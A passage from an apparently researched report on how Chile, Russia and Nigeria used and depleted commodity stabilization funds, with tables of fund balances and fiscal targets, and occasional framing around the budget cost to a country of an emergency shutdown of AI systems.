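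The 3.1 per cent comes from a new method that the finance ministry announced in 2026. The last quarter of 2025 shows why the old one needed changing. Codelco paid the Treasury 466 billion pesos that quarter, and officials subtracted 987 billion of supposedly temporary revenue. The result was minus 520 billion, which implied that the Treasury would have had to pay Codelco at a normal copper price. For the whole year, the old method counted only 74 billion pesos of revenue from Codelco as lasting, or 0.02 per cent of GDP, compared with an average of 0.9 per cent since 2001.

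Under the old method, officials can subtract money that the Treasury never received, because Codelco does not hand over the proceeds of each sale. Dipres' *Para perfeccionar la regla fiscal* (2026) explains that the company may reinvest profits, defer taxes or pay its dividends at a different time. An official advisory committee warned of this error in 2011. Under the new method, officials start from the copper revenue that the Treasury did receive and estimate how much of it depends on the price.

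Chile's independent fiscal council, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, had raised the same problem, according to its *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026). That makes this criticism harder to dismiss as an excuse, even though Dipres published it in the last weeks of a government that had just missed its target. The government still missed its 2025 target, a structural deficit of 1.6 per cent of GDP, by 1.5 points under the new method, compared with 2.1 points under the old one.

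### The law, the funds and the council

For its first five years, the rule was only a policy that ministers chose to follow. The Fiscal Responsibility Law of 2006 required each new president to announce a policy for the structural balance within 90 days of taking office. The president chooses the target, so a government can comply by announcing a deficit target.

The law also created two funds. The Pension Reserve Fund is a savings fund for future state pensions, and the original law required a deposit of at least 0.2 per cent of GDP every year, even when the budget was in deficit. The Economic and Social Stabilization Fund opened in 2007 with about US$2.6 billion, nearly all of it from an older copper fund. It receives any budget surplus above 1 per cent of GDP, minus certain other payments. The finance minister can withdraw money from it by decree to cover a deficit or repay debt.

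The stabilization fund receives money only when the whole budget is in surplus, so copper revenue above the reference price can go unsaved. In 2025 Dipres classed about 2,400 billion pesos of copper revenue as temporary, but the budget was in deficit, and the money helped to pay for current spending.

Chile's fiscal council, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, dates from 2019. It checks how Dipres calculates the cyclical adjustment, and since a reform of August 2024 it has also monitored the forecasts for debt and for the Treasury's assets. It can't block a budget. For 2025 the council confirmed that Dipres had applied the method correctly, but the government still missed the target.

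### The copper boom and the crisis of 2009

Copper sold for an average of about US$1.67 a pound in 2005 and for more than US$3 in each of the next three years. The panel's reference price hardly moved, and for the 2007 budget it was US$1.21. The government was also aiming for a structural surplus of 1 per cent of GDP, so it had to leave most of the windfall unspent. The actual surplus reached about 8 per cent of GDP in 2007.

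Andrés Velasco, finance minister under President Michelle Bachelet, had to defend this surplus in a country with poor schools and low pensions. Students had held large street protests in 2006, and politicians in the governing coalition wanted to spend more of the copper money. Velasco let spending grow as the reference price rose, and the government lowered its target to a surplus of 0.5 per cent for 2008, but he refused to spend the windfall itself. In November 2008 striking public employees burned an effigy of him in Santiago.

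Copper fell from about US$4 a pound in July 2008 to less than US$1.40 in December. In January 2009 the government announced a stimulus of US$4 billion, close to 3 per cent of GDP. It included cash grants for poor families, public works, tax cuts and US$1 billion of new capital for Codelco. The Treasury withdrew about US$9.3 billion from the stabilization fund that year, which helped replace lost revenue and pay for the stimulus.

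The fund held mainly foreign government bonds and bank deposits, and it gained value in 2008 while share prices collapsed. The government could therefore draw on the fund when it needed the money, without having lost part of its savings in the same crisis.

Bachelet's approval rating rose from around 40 per cent in 2008 to more than 80 per cent when she left office in March 2010, although her coalition lost the presidential election. Velasco became one of her most popular ministers. Cash grants in a recession would probably have pleased voters anyway, but the government could pay for them without heavy borrowing because it had kept saving copper revenue despite the protests.

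Chile didn't keep to its rule even in its best-known success. The government lowered the target for 2009 to a structural balance of zero, and an official committee later put that year's structural deficit at about 3 per cent of GDP. The slump was also short, with copper back above US$3 by the end of 2009. The episode shows that the fund could cover one very bad year, but not what would have happened if the price had stayed low.

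### What remains in the funds

The stabilization fund never returned to its 2008 level:

| End of year | Stabilization fund, US$ billion | Pension Reserve Fund, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 20.2 | 2.5 |
| 2009 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| 2019 | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| 2020 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| 2021 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The government spent most of what was left during the pandemic, particularly in 2021, when it paid an emergency income to most households. It deposited about US$6 billion in 2022 but later withdrew much of that. At the end of 2025 the stabilization fund held roughly US$4 billion, or about 1 per cent of GDP, compared with more than a tenth in 2008.

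The Treasury's total financial assets, including both funds, should be US$14.7 billion at the end of 2026. The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo considers these assets, and the stabilization fund in particular, too small for a crisis, and recommends a plan to refill the fund gradually.

Meanwhile, central government debt rose from about 5 per cent of GDP in 2008 to 41.7 per cent in 2025. Net of borrowing, Chile has saved nothing since the boom. Dipres says in the government's defence that the debt ratio did not rise in 2025, for the first time in almost two decades, and that the government withdrew nothing from the stabilization fund that year. Favourable exchange rates and higher GDP than expected helped keep the debt ratio from rising.

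### Looser targets and missed ones

Governments lowered their ambitions in stages. After the surplus targets of the boom and the zero target of 2009, President Sebastián Piñera aimed for a structural deficit of 1 per cent of GDP by 2014. Bachelet returned to office promising a structural balance by 2018 and gave up that goal in 2015. Pandemic spending then pushed the structural deficit above 10 per cent in 2021. After a brief return to balance in 2022, President Gabriel Boric's government missed its target three years in a row:

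| Year | Target, per cent of GDP | Result, per cent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| 2024 | −1.9 | −3.3 |
| 2025 | −1.1, later −1.6 | −3.7 |

The government loosened the 2025 target during the year, using a provision that allows a new target for "other extraordinary causes". No government had used the provision before. It is a poor escape clause because the phrase is broad enough to cover almost any disappointment. The looser target made little difference.

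The main problem in 2025 was low revenue rather than unplanned spending. Dipres reports that the government spent 99.5 per cent of the approved budget. In its previous quarterly report, Dipres had expected a structural deficit of 2.2 per cent of GDP. The provisional deficit was 1.3 points larger, because non-mining taxes brought in less than expected and the copper adjustments were larger. Excluding the pandemic, non-mining taxes had their worst year in a decade.

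A law against tax evasion shows how such errors arise. Officials had expected it to raise 0.73 per cent of GDP in 2026 and 1.46 per cent a year once it took full effect. The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo reports that Dipres has cut these estimates to 0.12 and about 0.5 per cent. The law's temporary measures raised only 13.6 per cent of what officials had forecast.

The cyclical adjustment does not protect against this kind of error, since officials use it to remove temporary swings from revenue that arrives. If they expect too much from a new tax, they set spending too high, and the government can miss its target even when every ministry stays within its budget. The council blames two decades of deterioration on laws that committed the state to lasting spending based on optimistic revenue forecasts.

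After missing its 2025 target, the government had to propose corrections. José Antonio Kast's administration, which took office in March 2026, cut that year's planned spending by US$1.4 billion. But Dipres recognised about US$3.4 billion of extra costs, even after using up its reserves for such commitments. The health ministry, for instance, was to lose US$479 million while facing US$1.36 billion in new spending pressures.

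In June 2026 Kast's government also abandoned the goal of a structural balance by 2030. It now plans to cut the deficit from 2.6 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 1.8 per cent in 2027, and then by 0.1 points a year to 1.5 per cent in 2030. Gross debt is supposed to stay below 45 per cent of GDP, which officials call the prudent level. On Dipres' projections from May, debt would pass that level in 2028. In the council's central scenario, debt peaks at 48 per cent in 2033.

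The fiscal council has since concluded that the government will probably meet its target for 2026, for the first time in four years, though it still sees risks from the debt. The new target and method would have a good deal to do with that. The 2026 budget originally aimed for a structural deficit of 1.1 per cent. In May Dipres projected a deficit of 3.7 per cent under the old method and 2.8 per cent under the new one, so a result of 2.6 per cent would be about 3.5 per cent under the old method.

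### An extra 99 cents a pound

In early September 2026 the finance ministry published the reference copper price for the 2027 budget. The panel of 24 economists put it at US$5.37 a pound, up 22.6 per cent from US$4.38 (CNN Chile, *Presupuesto 2027*). *Cobre, “el salvavidas” de Jorge Quiroz que le da un mayor espacio* (Alonso, 2026) cites experts who estimate the extra structural revenue at about US$2 billion.

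According to Dipres, each one-cent change in the reference price changed structural revenue by an average of US$34 million from 2001 to 2025. At that rate, a 99-cent increase would add a larger sum, almost US$3.4 billion.

Part of the difference is due to Codelco selling less copper now. On the 1.26 million tonnes it sold in 2025, one cent a pound is worth about US$28 million, and 99 cents about US$2.7 billion. Inflation also accounts for some of the 99 cents, since each reference price is in the money of its own budget year. The new method may well explain the rest, because officials no longer treat every dollar of Codelco's sales as if it reached the Treasury.

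Even US$2 billion is about 2 per cent of central government spending. Finance minister Jorge Quiroz had planned to let spending grow by 0 to 1 per cent in 2027. CNN Chile's *Está lleno de errores* reports that after the new price came out he said the increase could exceed 1 per cent, though he did not name copper as the reason. The extra revenue also makes the target easier to reach. In May Dipres projected a structural deficit of 2.0 per cent of GDP for 2027, slightly above the target of 1.8 per cent. If nothing else changed, an improvement of 0.5 per cent of GDP would reduce the deficit to 1.5 per cent.

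The rule would let the government spend all of the money, but several economists urged it not to. Torres Delgado, in *La tentación del eventual espacio fiscal*, argued that the money should go towards repairing the public finances rather than new permanent commitments. Macarena García of the think tank Libertad y Desarrollo wanted to use a large part of it to refill the stabilization fund, according to La Tercera's *Presupuesto 2027*. In the same article, Matías Acevedo, a former budget director, called the new reference price optimistic and warned against letting spending grow because of it.

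### Has the panel become procyclical?

The timing of the panel's estimates looks bad. They were due a week after copper closed at a record US$6.74 a pound on 17 August, according to La Tercera's *Expertos que integran el comité del PIB tendencial anticipan alza para 2027*. In June, economists had expected a reference price of around US$5.

The panel also followed the market much more closely than it did in the earlier boom. In 2006 the copper price rose by 83 per cent and the panel raised the next reference price by 22 per cent. In 2026 it made almost the same increase after a rise of only about 40 per cent. The gap between the two prices, which is what produces the saving, has narrowed too:

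| Budget year | Market price, US$ a pound | Reference price, US$ a pound | Reference as per cent of market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3.23 | 1.21 | 37 |
| 2012 | 3.61 | 3.02 | 84 |
| 2016 | 2.21 | 2.98 | 135 |
| 2025 | 4.51 | 4.09 | 91 |
| 2026, to late November | 6.14 | 4.38 | 71 |
| 2027, ministry forecast | 5.65 | 5.37 | 95 |

The 2006 panel's forecast of US$1.21 was much too low, since copper's average price has never fallen back to that level, but the mistake filled the fund. Later panels learned from it and more than doubled the reference price by 2012, shortly before the boom ended. By 2016 copper was selling for about a quarter less than the reference price, and the rule allowed the government to spend copper revenue it wasn't receiving.

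There is a reasonable case for the new figure. The panel has to forecast prices over ten years, and a price can rise for lasting reasons, such as tighter supply. Chile's output fell by 8.5 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. The panel's figure was also almost a fifth below the price at the end of August, so the panel didn't simply copy the market.

The panel still seems procyclical, though less so than the market. Its members have no reliable long-run average to return to, a problem that Ossowski also found with oil, so recent prices influence them. The lithium rule suggests a more cautious alternative. A five-year average of copper prices, including 2026, would give a reference price of about US$4.50. The average would also be slow to reflect a lasting rise, and spending would be lower in the meantime.

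In late November copper fell for the tenth trading day in a row, to US$5.52 a pound, CNN Chile's *Cobre suma diez caídas consecutivas y ya cotiza bajo el precio* reported. That was 18 per cent below the record and less than 3 per cent above the reference price of US$5.37. If copper falls below the reference price in 2027, the rule will let the government borrow to make up the difference.

The fall was partly caused by doubt about investment in AI, which had been driving demand for copper that year. Chile can depend on AI companies to some extent without taxing them. If governments ordered AI systems to shut down and companies stopped building data centres, Chile's copper revenue would probably fall too.

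### If the copper money stopped

Copper brought the Treasury about 7,040 billion pesos in 2025. Without it, the actual deficit would have been 4.9 per cent of GDP instead of 2.8 per cent. The stabilization fund could have replaced the lost revenue for a little over six months.

Dipres counted 4,637 billion pesos of that revenue as lasting, and the rule allowed the government to spend this amount every year. To replace it permanently, a fund earning 3 per cent after inflation would need to hold about 155,000 billion pesos, or 46 per cent of GDP. Chile's stabilization fund holds about 1 per cent of GDP. Even a government that had met every target would not have built a large enough fund, because the rule requires it to save only the temporary part of copper revenue. Chile therefore fails the stop test because of how the rule is designed, and the missed targets add to the shortfall.

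The rule's effect would depend on how the revenue ended. If the price collapsed while the mines kept producing, officials would class the loss as temporary and the government could borrow to cover it, at least until the panel lowered the reference price the following year. If the mines closed, there would be no sales to adjust, so the lasting revenue would disappear from the calculation at once. To meet its target, the government would then have to cut spending by nearly 6 per cent or raise the money through other taxes. An emergency withdrawal of AI would be closer to closing the mines, because the systems that produced the revenue would no longer be running.

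## Russia's oil funds and the rules that were rewritten

Since 2004, Russia has saved the oil revenue it earns above a set price, much as Chile does with copper. But Russian governments write the price into law themselves, without a panel of economists, and they have changed or suspended the rule about ten times. Russia still had large savings when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and these helped the government pay for a war it had chosen to start, although Western governments froze about half of the country's foreign reserves. Taxes, borrowing and current oil revenue paid for far more of the war than the savings did.

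### The Stabilization Fund of 2004

Russia's deposit rule used a reference price, known locally as the *cut-off price*. It began at $20 for a barrel of Urals, the country's main export blend. In 2004, when Urals averaged about $34, the budget kept the taxes due on the first $20, and the export duty and extraction tax due on the other $14 went into the Stabilization Fund. Taxes on gas and refined products stayed in the budget.

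The government could use the fund to cover a deficit when the oil price fell below the cut-off. It could also spend money on other purposes once the fund held more than 500 billion roubles, according to the Russian Ministry of Finance's *Stabilization fund of the Russian Federation*. The fund passed that level within a year.

Alexei Kudrin, the finance minister who designed the fund, wanted to use the surplus only to repay debt and fill gaps in pension funding. Business Recorder's *Save or spend Russia faces oil revenue dilemma* (2004) reported that by August 2004 the defence and agriculture ministries were pressing him to release more. The industry minister, Viktor Khristenko, proposed a "development fund" for strategic projects. According to RFE/RL, Kudrin offered to raise the cut-off to $21.50, which would have left more money in the budget. The government raised it to $27 from 2006.

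The oil price rose much faster than the cut-off, so the fund kept growing. Astrov (2007), in *The Russian Oil Fund as a Tool of Stabilization and Sterilization*, calculates that the government used 1.25 trillion roubles from it to repay foreign debt early, about a third of the money paid in by the end of 2006. The fund still held 2.35 trillion roubles, or 9 per cent of GDP, so Russia was saving more than it borrowed. Astrov also cites an estimate that the budget would have had only a small deficit if oil had fallen back to $20 a barrel.

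### Two slumps and a stricter rule

In February 2008 the government split the fund in two, a compromise between saving the money and spending it. The Reserve Fund, which started with about $125 billion, was a stabilization fund invested in safe foreign bonds. The National Welfare Fund received about $32 billion and could hold riskier investments. Kudrin's ministry also replaced the cut-off price with a limit, set as a percentage of GDP, on how much oil and gas money the budget could use.

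The limit lasted about a year. When the price of oil fell by roughly a third in 2009, the government suspended the limit and drew the Reserve Fund down from $137 billion to $60 billion in twelve months. By the end of 2010 the fund held about $25 billion. Kudrin lost his job in 2011 after publicly opposing plans for higher military spending.

A new rule took effect in 2013 under his successor, Anton Siluanov. It set the cut-off at the average oil price of the previous five years, a period that was to lengthen gradually to ten. The cut-off was $91 for 2013 and $96 for 2015. An average of past prices is cautious only while prices are rising, and in January 2016 Urals sold for less than $30. The government suspended the rule and emptied the Reserve Fund by the end of 2017. A weak rouble made the money last longer, because each dollar in the fund bought about twice as many roubles in 2016 as in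 early 2014.

With the Reserve Fund nearly gone, Siluanov and the central bank won support for a much stricter rule. From 2017 the cut-off price was $40 a barrel, rising by 2 per cent a year. The government could spend what oil and gas would bring in at that price, plus its other revenue and an amount equal to the interest on its debt. The National Welfare Fund became the only fund and received all the oil and gas revenue earned above the cut-off. By early 2022 its *liquid part*, the money not tied up in domestic investments, was worth $113.5 billion.

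### The frozen reserves

Russian officials had worried about sanctions and lawsuits for years. Until 2006 the finance ministry kept the first fund in roubles at the central bank, where it earned no interest, because the ministry feared that foreign courts might freeze assets held abroad. It then moved the money into dollars, euros and pounds. In June 2021 Siluanov announced that the fund would sell its dollars to avoid US sanctions. The planned mix was 40 per cent euros, 30 per cent yuan, 20 per cent gold, 5 per cent pounds and 5 per cent yen, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies (BOFIT 2021).

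Half of the liquid part would therefore still be in the currencies of America's allies. After the invasion in February 2022, the European Union, Britain and Japan joined the United States in freezing around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's assets. The central bank managed the fund's liquid part together with its own reserves, so the freeze also covered the fund's euros, pounds and yen. If the fund's currency mix matched the plan, about $57 billion of it was frozen.

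The finance ministry could still get roubles for this money. Its euros were a balance in an account at the central bank, which could cancel the balance and credit the budget with new roubles to pay soldiers and pensioners. But nobody could use the frozen euros to buy imports or support the exchange rate, and paying for spending with newly created roubles tends to raise inflation. A government without its own currency could not fund its spending this way.

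The ministry then changed what the fund could hold. It eliminated the fund's holdings of pounds and yen by the end of 2022 and of euros during 2023, and set a new target of 60 per cent yuan and 40 per cent gold. The fund is now harder for Western governments to block, but it depends on one foreign currency and on the price of gold.

### A looser rule during the war

The central bank had already stopped buying currency for the fund in late January 2022, hoping to calm the markets, according to BOFIT (2022). After the invasion the government suspended the rule and spent the extra revenue from that year's high oil prices. For 2023 it allowed itself to spend 8 trillion roubles of oil and gas revenue whatever the price. In 2024 it brought back a cut-off price but set it at $60, up from about $44 under the old rule.

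Siluanov began pressing for a lower cut-off in the spring of 2025, when Urals slipped below $60, according to The Moscow Times' *Finance Ministry Suspends March FX and Gold Operations to Adjust ‘Budget Rule’* (2026). A high cut-off empties a fund quickly when oil is cheap. With oil at $40, the fund must replace the taxes on $19 a barrel if the cut-off is $59, but on $10 if it is $50. In early 2026 Urals sold for around $40, and Lenta.ru's *В России скрыли данные о доходах от продажи нефти и газа* (2026) warned that the fund could run out before the end of the year.

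On 4 March the ministry stopped buying and selling currency under the rule while it prepared to lower the cut-off. Conflict in the Middle East then raised oil prices, and lowering the cut-off no longer seemed urgent. Later that month a deputy finance minister, Vladimir Kolychev, said that the lower cut-off would apply only from the following year. Mail.ru's *Минфин раскрыл срок возврата к сделкам с валютой по бюджетному правилу* (2026) reported that the ministry had extended the pause to 1 July and promised to take the postponed transactions into account afterwards. Siluanov insisted that the government had only paused the rule, but the pause stopped its deposits just as oil became expensive.

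| Years | Cut-off price, $ a barrel | Who or what lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 20 | Kudrin |
| 2006–2007 | 27 | Ministries that wanted to spend more |
| 2008–2012 | None; limit as per cent of GDP, soon suspended | Kudrin, then the financial crisis |
| 2013–2015 | 91 to 96 | Finance ministry under Siluanov |
| 2017–2021 | 40, rising by 2 per cent a year | Siluanov and the central bank |
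| 2022–2023 | None; fixed sum of 8 trillion roubles in 2023 | The cost of the war |
| 2024–2025 | 60 | The cost of the war |
| 2026 | 59 | Finance ministry |
| 2027–2030 | 50 | Siluanov |

Russia's government adopted its strictest recent rules, in 2017 and for 2027, after low oil prices had drained its savings. It adopted looser ones after years of high prices or when it needed money for the war. Chile's reference price has also tended to follow the market.

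### What remains in the fund

| | Before the invasion | 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid part, trillion roubles | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| Liquid part, $ billion | 113.5 | 44.4 |
| Gold, tonnes | 405.7 | 131.7 |

In 2026 the whole fund was worth 13.1 trillion roubles, or 5.6 per cent of GDP, but the liquid part was only 1.5 per cent of GDP (Interfax, *ФНБ в октябре вырос на 70,7 млрд руб*, 2026). The other 9.5 trillion includes the state's controlling stake in the bank Sberbank, deposits at a state development bank and money for infrastructure. The government can't easily sell such assets in a crisis.

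The ministry also keeps investing more of the fund's money in domestic projects. In October 2026 it put 24 billion roubles into Russian helicopters for airlines to lease, and smaller sums into ships and new trains for the St Petersburg metro, according to Vedomosti's *ФНБ России вырос на 70,7 млрд рублей в октябре* (2026). In early 2022 the rules had allowed new projects of this kind only if liquid assets exceeded 10 per cent of GDP, though projects already planned could go ahead (BOFIT, 2022).

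Russia has other resources besides the liquid part of the fund. The Bell's *No, Russia isn’t about to run out of money* notes that the government could sell fund assets such as the Sberbank shares, or transfer some of the central bank's reserves into the fund. The Bell estimates that about $350 billion of those reserves are not frozen. Predictions that the war will end when the fund runs out are therefore unconvincing.

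### The budget for 2027

Vladimir Putin signed the 2027 budget on 30 November 2026. It provides for 48.7 trillion roubles of spending and 43.3 trillion of revenue, leaving a deficit of 5.4 trillion, or 2.2 per cent of GDP, according to Kommersant's *Путин подписал закон о федеральном бюджете на 2027–2029 годы*. Defence receives a record 17.1 trillion, 35 per cent of spending. The cut-off price falls to $50, stays there until 2030, and then rises by 2 per cent a year.

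The ministry told state media that the lower cut-off would make the budget less dependent on unstable oil and gas revenue. But Kolyandr (2026), in *Russia's 2027 Budget*, suspects that the plan for a smaller deficit and new savings is meant to give the central bank a reason to cut interest rates. He notes that the government has missed every deficit target since the invasion. It planned a deficit of 1.6 per cent of GDP for 2026 but by October expected 3.2 per cent.

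The stricter cut-off came with a companion law that lets spending exceed the rule's ceiling by 1.5 trillion roubles in 2027 and by another 0.5 trillion in 2028, according to Prime's *Путин подписал закон об особенностях исполнения федерального бюджета в 2027 году* (2026). The budget is based on 7 trillion roubles of oil and gas revenue at an oil price of $53. If revenue moves in proportion to the price, lowering the cut-off from $59 to $50 cuts permitted spending by about 1.2 trillion roubles. Oil taxes usually fall faster than the price, so the cut may be somewhat larger. Either way, the exception cancels most or all of the tightening in its first year.

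At $53 a barrel, the fund would receive the taxes on only $3 of the price. On the same rough assumption, that is 0.4 trillion roubles, while the government would run a deficit more than ten times as large and cover it mainly by borrowing. Russia would be adding far more to its debt than to its fund, as Ghana did.

If oil and gas revenue stopped completely, the liquid part could replace it for about six months. Chile's stabilization fund could replace the country's copper revenue for a similar period.

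### How much of the war the fund paid for

The Moscow Times' *Дефицит российского бюджета вырос до 5,2 триллиона рублей* (2026) cites an estimate by the economist Janis Kluge that Russia spent 47 trillion roubles on its army and weapons from 2022 to 2025. Over nearly the same period, the fund's liquid part fell by 5.6 trillion roubles, about an eighth of that sum. This is only a rough guide to the fund's share of the spending, because new deposits and a higher gold price offset some of the withdrawals, and some of the money went into domestic projects instead of the budget.

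Current oil and gas revenue contributed much more. It reached a record of about 11.6 trillion roubles in 2022, the war's first year, because prices rose sharply and sanctions did not immediately stop Russia's exports. By 2025 it had fallen to 8.4 trillion, about 2.5 trillion less than the ministry had originally expected, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

By 2026 the fund was a minor source of money. The government spent almost 38 trillion roubles in the first ten months. Revenue outside oil and gas covered 26 trillion of this, oil and gas revenue covered 6.4 trillion, and the remaining 5.2 trillion was the deficit. In the first quarter the government used almost 0.46 trillion from the fund (Korsunskaya and Teterevleva, 2026, *Russia's national wealth fund liquid assets down to $47.8bln*). An increase in value added tax raised 3.2 trillion, seven times as much. High oil prices helped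 less than they might have, because a strong rouble and payments to oil companies for keeping domestic fuel cheap offset much of the gain.

Borrowing is set to grow further. The ceiling for domestic state debt is 48.1 trillion roubles at the start of 2028 and 62 trillion two years later, according to AiF's *Госдума приняла закон о федеральном бюджете на 2027-2029 годы*. The later figure is only about 22 per cent of the GDP expected for 2029. Russia can borrow this much partly because Kudrin used the first fund to repay debt in 2005 and 2006. Those repayments may have helped the wartime government as much as the money still in the fund.

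The fund probably helped most by giving the government time. It covered part of the deficit in the early years of the war, so the government could put off its major tax rises until 2025 and 2026. By then officials knew which revenue would last and how much they could borrow at home. But the National Bank of Ukraine, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's reserves decrease threefold, but potential to finance war remains* (2025), judges that Russia used up important reserves in 2022 and 2023 and has had less freedom since.

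### Paying for a government's own decision

Norway and Chile mostly drew on their funds after shocks that their governments had not caused, whereas Russia's government chose to start a war and then faced the financial consequences. A government ordering an emergency withdrawal of AI would also be causing its own budget shock, though for different reasons, but Russia could at least keep selling oil. TASS's *NWF increase in 2026 makes possible to be less concerned* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Siluanov credited past savings with softening the effect of sanctions on financial markets. The claim is plausible, though he had good reason to praise his own policy. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether Putin would have started the war if the fund had been empty.

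A fund meant to cover an AI withdrawal could also be frozen. If a country suspends AI systems that belong to companies in a more powerful country, and keeps its fund in that country's shares and bonds, the more powerful government could threaten to block the fund in a dispute over the suspension. This is much less likely after a safety order than after an invasion, but it would happen just when the country needed the money. Spreading the money across several countries reduces the risk only if they don't act together, and the countries that froze Russia's euros, pounds and yen did. Gold stored at home is safer from foreign governments, but it pays no interest and its price can fall.

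The withdrawal rule also did not stop Russia from using its savings for a war. A fund that helps a government afford a necessary but expensive order can also help it afford a disastrous one. A parliament could require an independent body to confirm the emergency before money could be taken from an AI fund, but ministers might not have time to wait for approval. Russia's history also suggests that a government with a compliant parliament would change the law.

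## Nigeria and Venezuela, where the funds were emptied

Russia rewrote its rule many times but still had savings when it went to war. Nigeria and Venezuela also built up large oil funds, then spent nearly all of the money. Nigeria's main fund held $19.7 billion at the end of 2008 and about half a million dollars in August 2025. Venezuela's fund lost almost nine tenths of its money in two years. In Nigeria, many politicians had a claim to the money and each preferred to have it immediately, while in Venezuela one president could change the rule almost at will.

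### How Nigeria's Excess Crude Account worked

Nigeria opened the Excess Crude Account in 2004, under President Olusegun Obasanjo. Each budget assumed an oil price, called the benchmark, and any revenue from prices above it was supposed to go into the account.

Politicians set the benchmark, which was a reference price. The finance ministry proposed a figure, and the National Assembly often raised it to make room for more spending. For 2011 the ministry proposed $65 a barrel and the Assembly chose $75. *When rainy day funds run dry* (Roy, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this change alone kept $8.7 billion out of the account, and that the state oil company, NNPC, and others withheld about $50 billion between 2005 and 2015. Both figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats all the money above the benchmark as the government's, even though foreign oil companies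 owned some of the barrels produced in Nigeria.

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2007 gave the account some legal basis. It allowed withdrawals only after the oil price had been below the benchmark for three months in a row. But it neither specified who could approve a withdrawal nor limited the amount, according to NEITI's *The Case for a Robust Oil Savings Fund for Nigeria* (2017), a study by the public body that audits the country's oil revenue.

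The constitution was a bigger problem. Section 162 requires revenue collected by the federation to go into the Federation Account, a common pool that the federal government shares with the 36 states and the local councils. An ordinary law cannot override the constitution, so state governors could argue that the federal government had no right to hold the money back.

### From $19.7 billion to half a million dollars

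At first the account worked well. In October 2009 the IMF (2009) credited the oil-price rule with breaking the link between public spending and the oil price. The average price of Nigerian oil fell from $97 a barrel in 2008 to $62 in 2009, which cut oil and gas revenue from 26.6 to 13.0 per cent of GDP. Public spending still rose by 10 per cent, because the government withdrew $19.3 billion from the account that year and paid in only $6.8 billion.

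Nigeria also had little external debt to set against these savings, only $4.5 billion at the end of 2008, which was less than a quarter of what the account held. A few years earlier the government had paid $12 billion to the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, in return for the cancellation of another $18 billion of debt.

The trouble began when the oil price recovered. In 2010 oil sold for about $79 a barrel, well above the benchmark of $67, so the government should have been refilling the account. Instead it raised public spending by 37 per cent, spent all its current oil revenue and withdrew more of its savings (IMF 2011).

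| Date | Balance, $ million | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 14,200 | High oil prices |
| End of 2008 | 19,700 | Record oil prices |
| End of 2009 | 7,100 | World recession |
| End of 2010 | 3,400 | Higher spending while oil was above the benchmark |
| 2012 | 9,700 | Oil above $110 |
| May 2013 | 5,270 | Fuel subsidies and payouts to the three levels of government |
| December 2015 | 2,100 | The same, then the fall in oil prices |
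| February 2018 | 2,300 | Small deposits |
| June 2020 | 72 | Military and other spending, then the pandemic |
| June 2022 | 0.38 | Navy ships, according to New Telegraph |
| August 2025 | 0.54 | No large deposits |

The last balance was $535,823, or about a quarter of a US cent for each Nigerian (The ICIR, *Nigeria's excess crude account rises slightly to $535,823*).

The account failed mainly because almost all the money paid into it was quickly withdrawn. Between 2005 and 2015 it took in $201.2 billion and paid out $204.7 billion. In 2011, when oil averaged about $114 a barrel, deposits came to $31.0 billion and withdrawals to $28.4 billion. Large sums therefore reached the account despite the raised benchmarks and the missing payments from NNPC.

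Much of the money went on keeping petrol cheap. About a fifth of the withdrawals came from the part of the account that received revenue from crude reserved for the domestic market. According to NEITI, 59 per cent of the money withdrawn from that part paid for fuel subsidies. The subsidies also worked against the account's purpose, because a higher oil price, which should have increased savings, also raised the cost of holding down the price of petrol. Nigerians protested whenever a government tried to end the subsidy.

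The federal, state and local governments also divided some of the money among themselves, $1 billion in 2012 and $2 billion in 2013, according to New Telegraph's *ECA Balance Rises 13.10% On Back Of Subsidy Removal*. In 2018 President Muhammadu Buhari paid $496 million for military aircraft before the National Assembly approved the purchase. Little was left when the pandemic arrived, and Nigeria borrowed $3.4 billion from the IMF.

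### The governors' case

All 36 governors went to the Supreme Court in 2008 to have the account declared unlawful, arguing that the constitution entitled them to their share of the money immediately. They answered calls for a rainy-day fund by saying that it was already raining. That is a serious argument in a country where many people lack clean water and electricity, although petrol subsidies were a poor way to help them.

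The governors also distrusted the federal government, and had reason to. NEITI reports that the records list the president, the central bank and a revenue-sharing committee as having approved withdrawals, so governors who left money in the account could not be sure it would still be there later.

Under the revenue formula, an average state government received roughly $6.5 million of every $1 billion shared out. A governor who agreed to save that money kept no separate claim to it, and he would probably be out of office by the next oil slump. Humphreys and Sandbu, in *The Political Economy of Natural Resource Funds*, describe this as a general problem in which politicians who may lose control of savings have a reason to spend early, even if everyone would gain from waiting.

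Goodluck Jonathan, president from 2010 to 2015, later blamed the loss on pressure from the governors. He recalled that the account held more than $20 billion at the start of his presidency and about $2 billion at the end. His starting figure is too high by the IMF's count, which puts the balance at $7.1 billion at the end of 2009, before he took office. But the balance still fell during his presidency, even though oil sold for more than $100 a barrel for over three years.

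The Supreme Court twice left the parties to seek a settlement, and they are still fighting over who owns the oil money, though the savings are gone. Tunji, in *States, FG clash over N3.12tn oil loan refund*, reports that in November 2026 the states were still demanding 3.12 trillion naira, roughly $2 billion, from the federal government. They say it kept more than its share of the proceeds of a loan backed by crude oil. NNPC is also in dispute with consultants for the federal government and the governors over $42.3 billion that it allegedly failed to pay in, and it insists it owes nothing, according to Addeh and Aborisade (2026), in *FAAC Reconciliation*.

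### The sovereign fund of 2011

Nigeria's leaders tried to start again with a proper law. In 2011 the National Assembly created the Nigeria Sovereign Investment Authority, which runs a savings fund for future generations, an infrastructure fund and a stabilization fund. The law gives the authority a professional board and requires audited accounts. It allows only the finance minister to order a stabilization payment, and only when the oil price is below the benchmark.

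The authority started with $1 billion. The federal government planned to add $2 billion from the Excess Crude Account, but the governors returned to court and blocked the transfer. By 2017 the authority had received only another $500 million.

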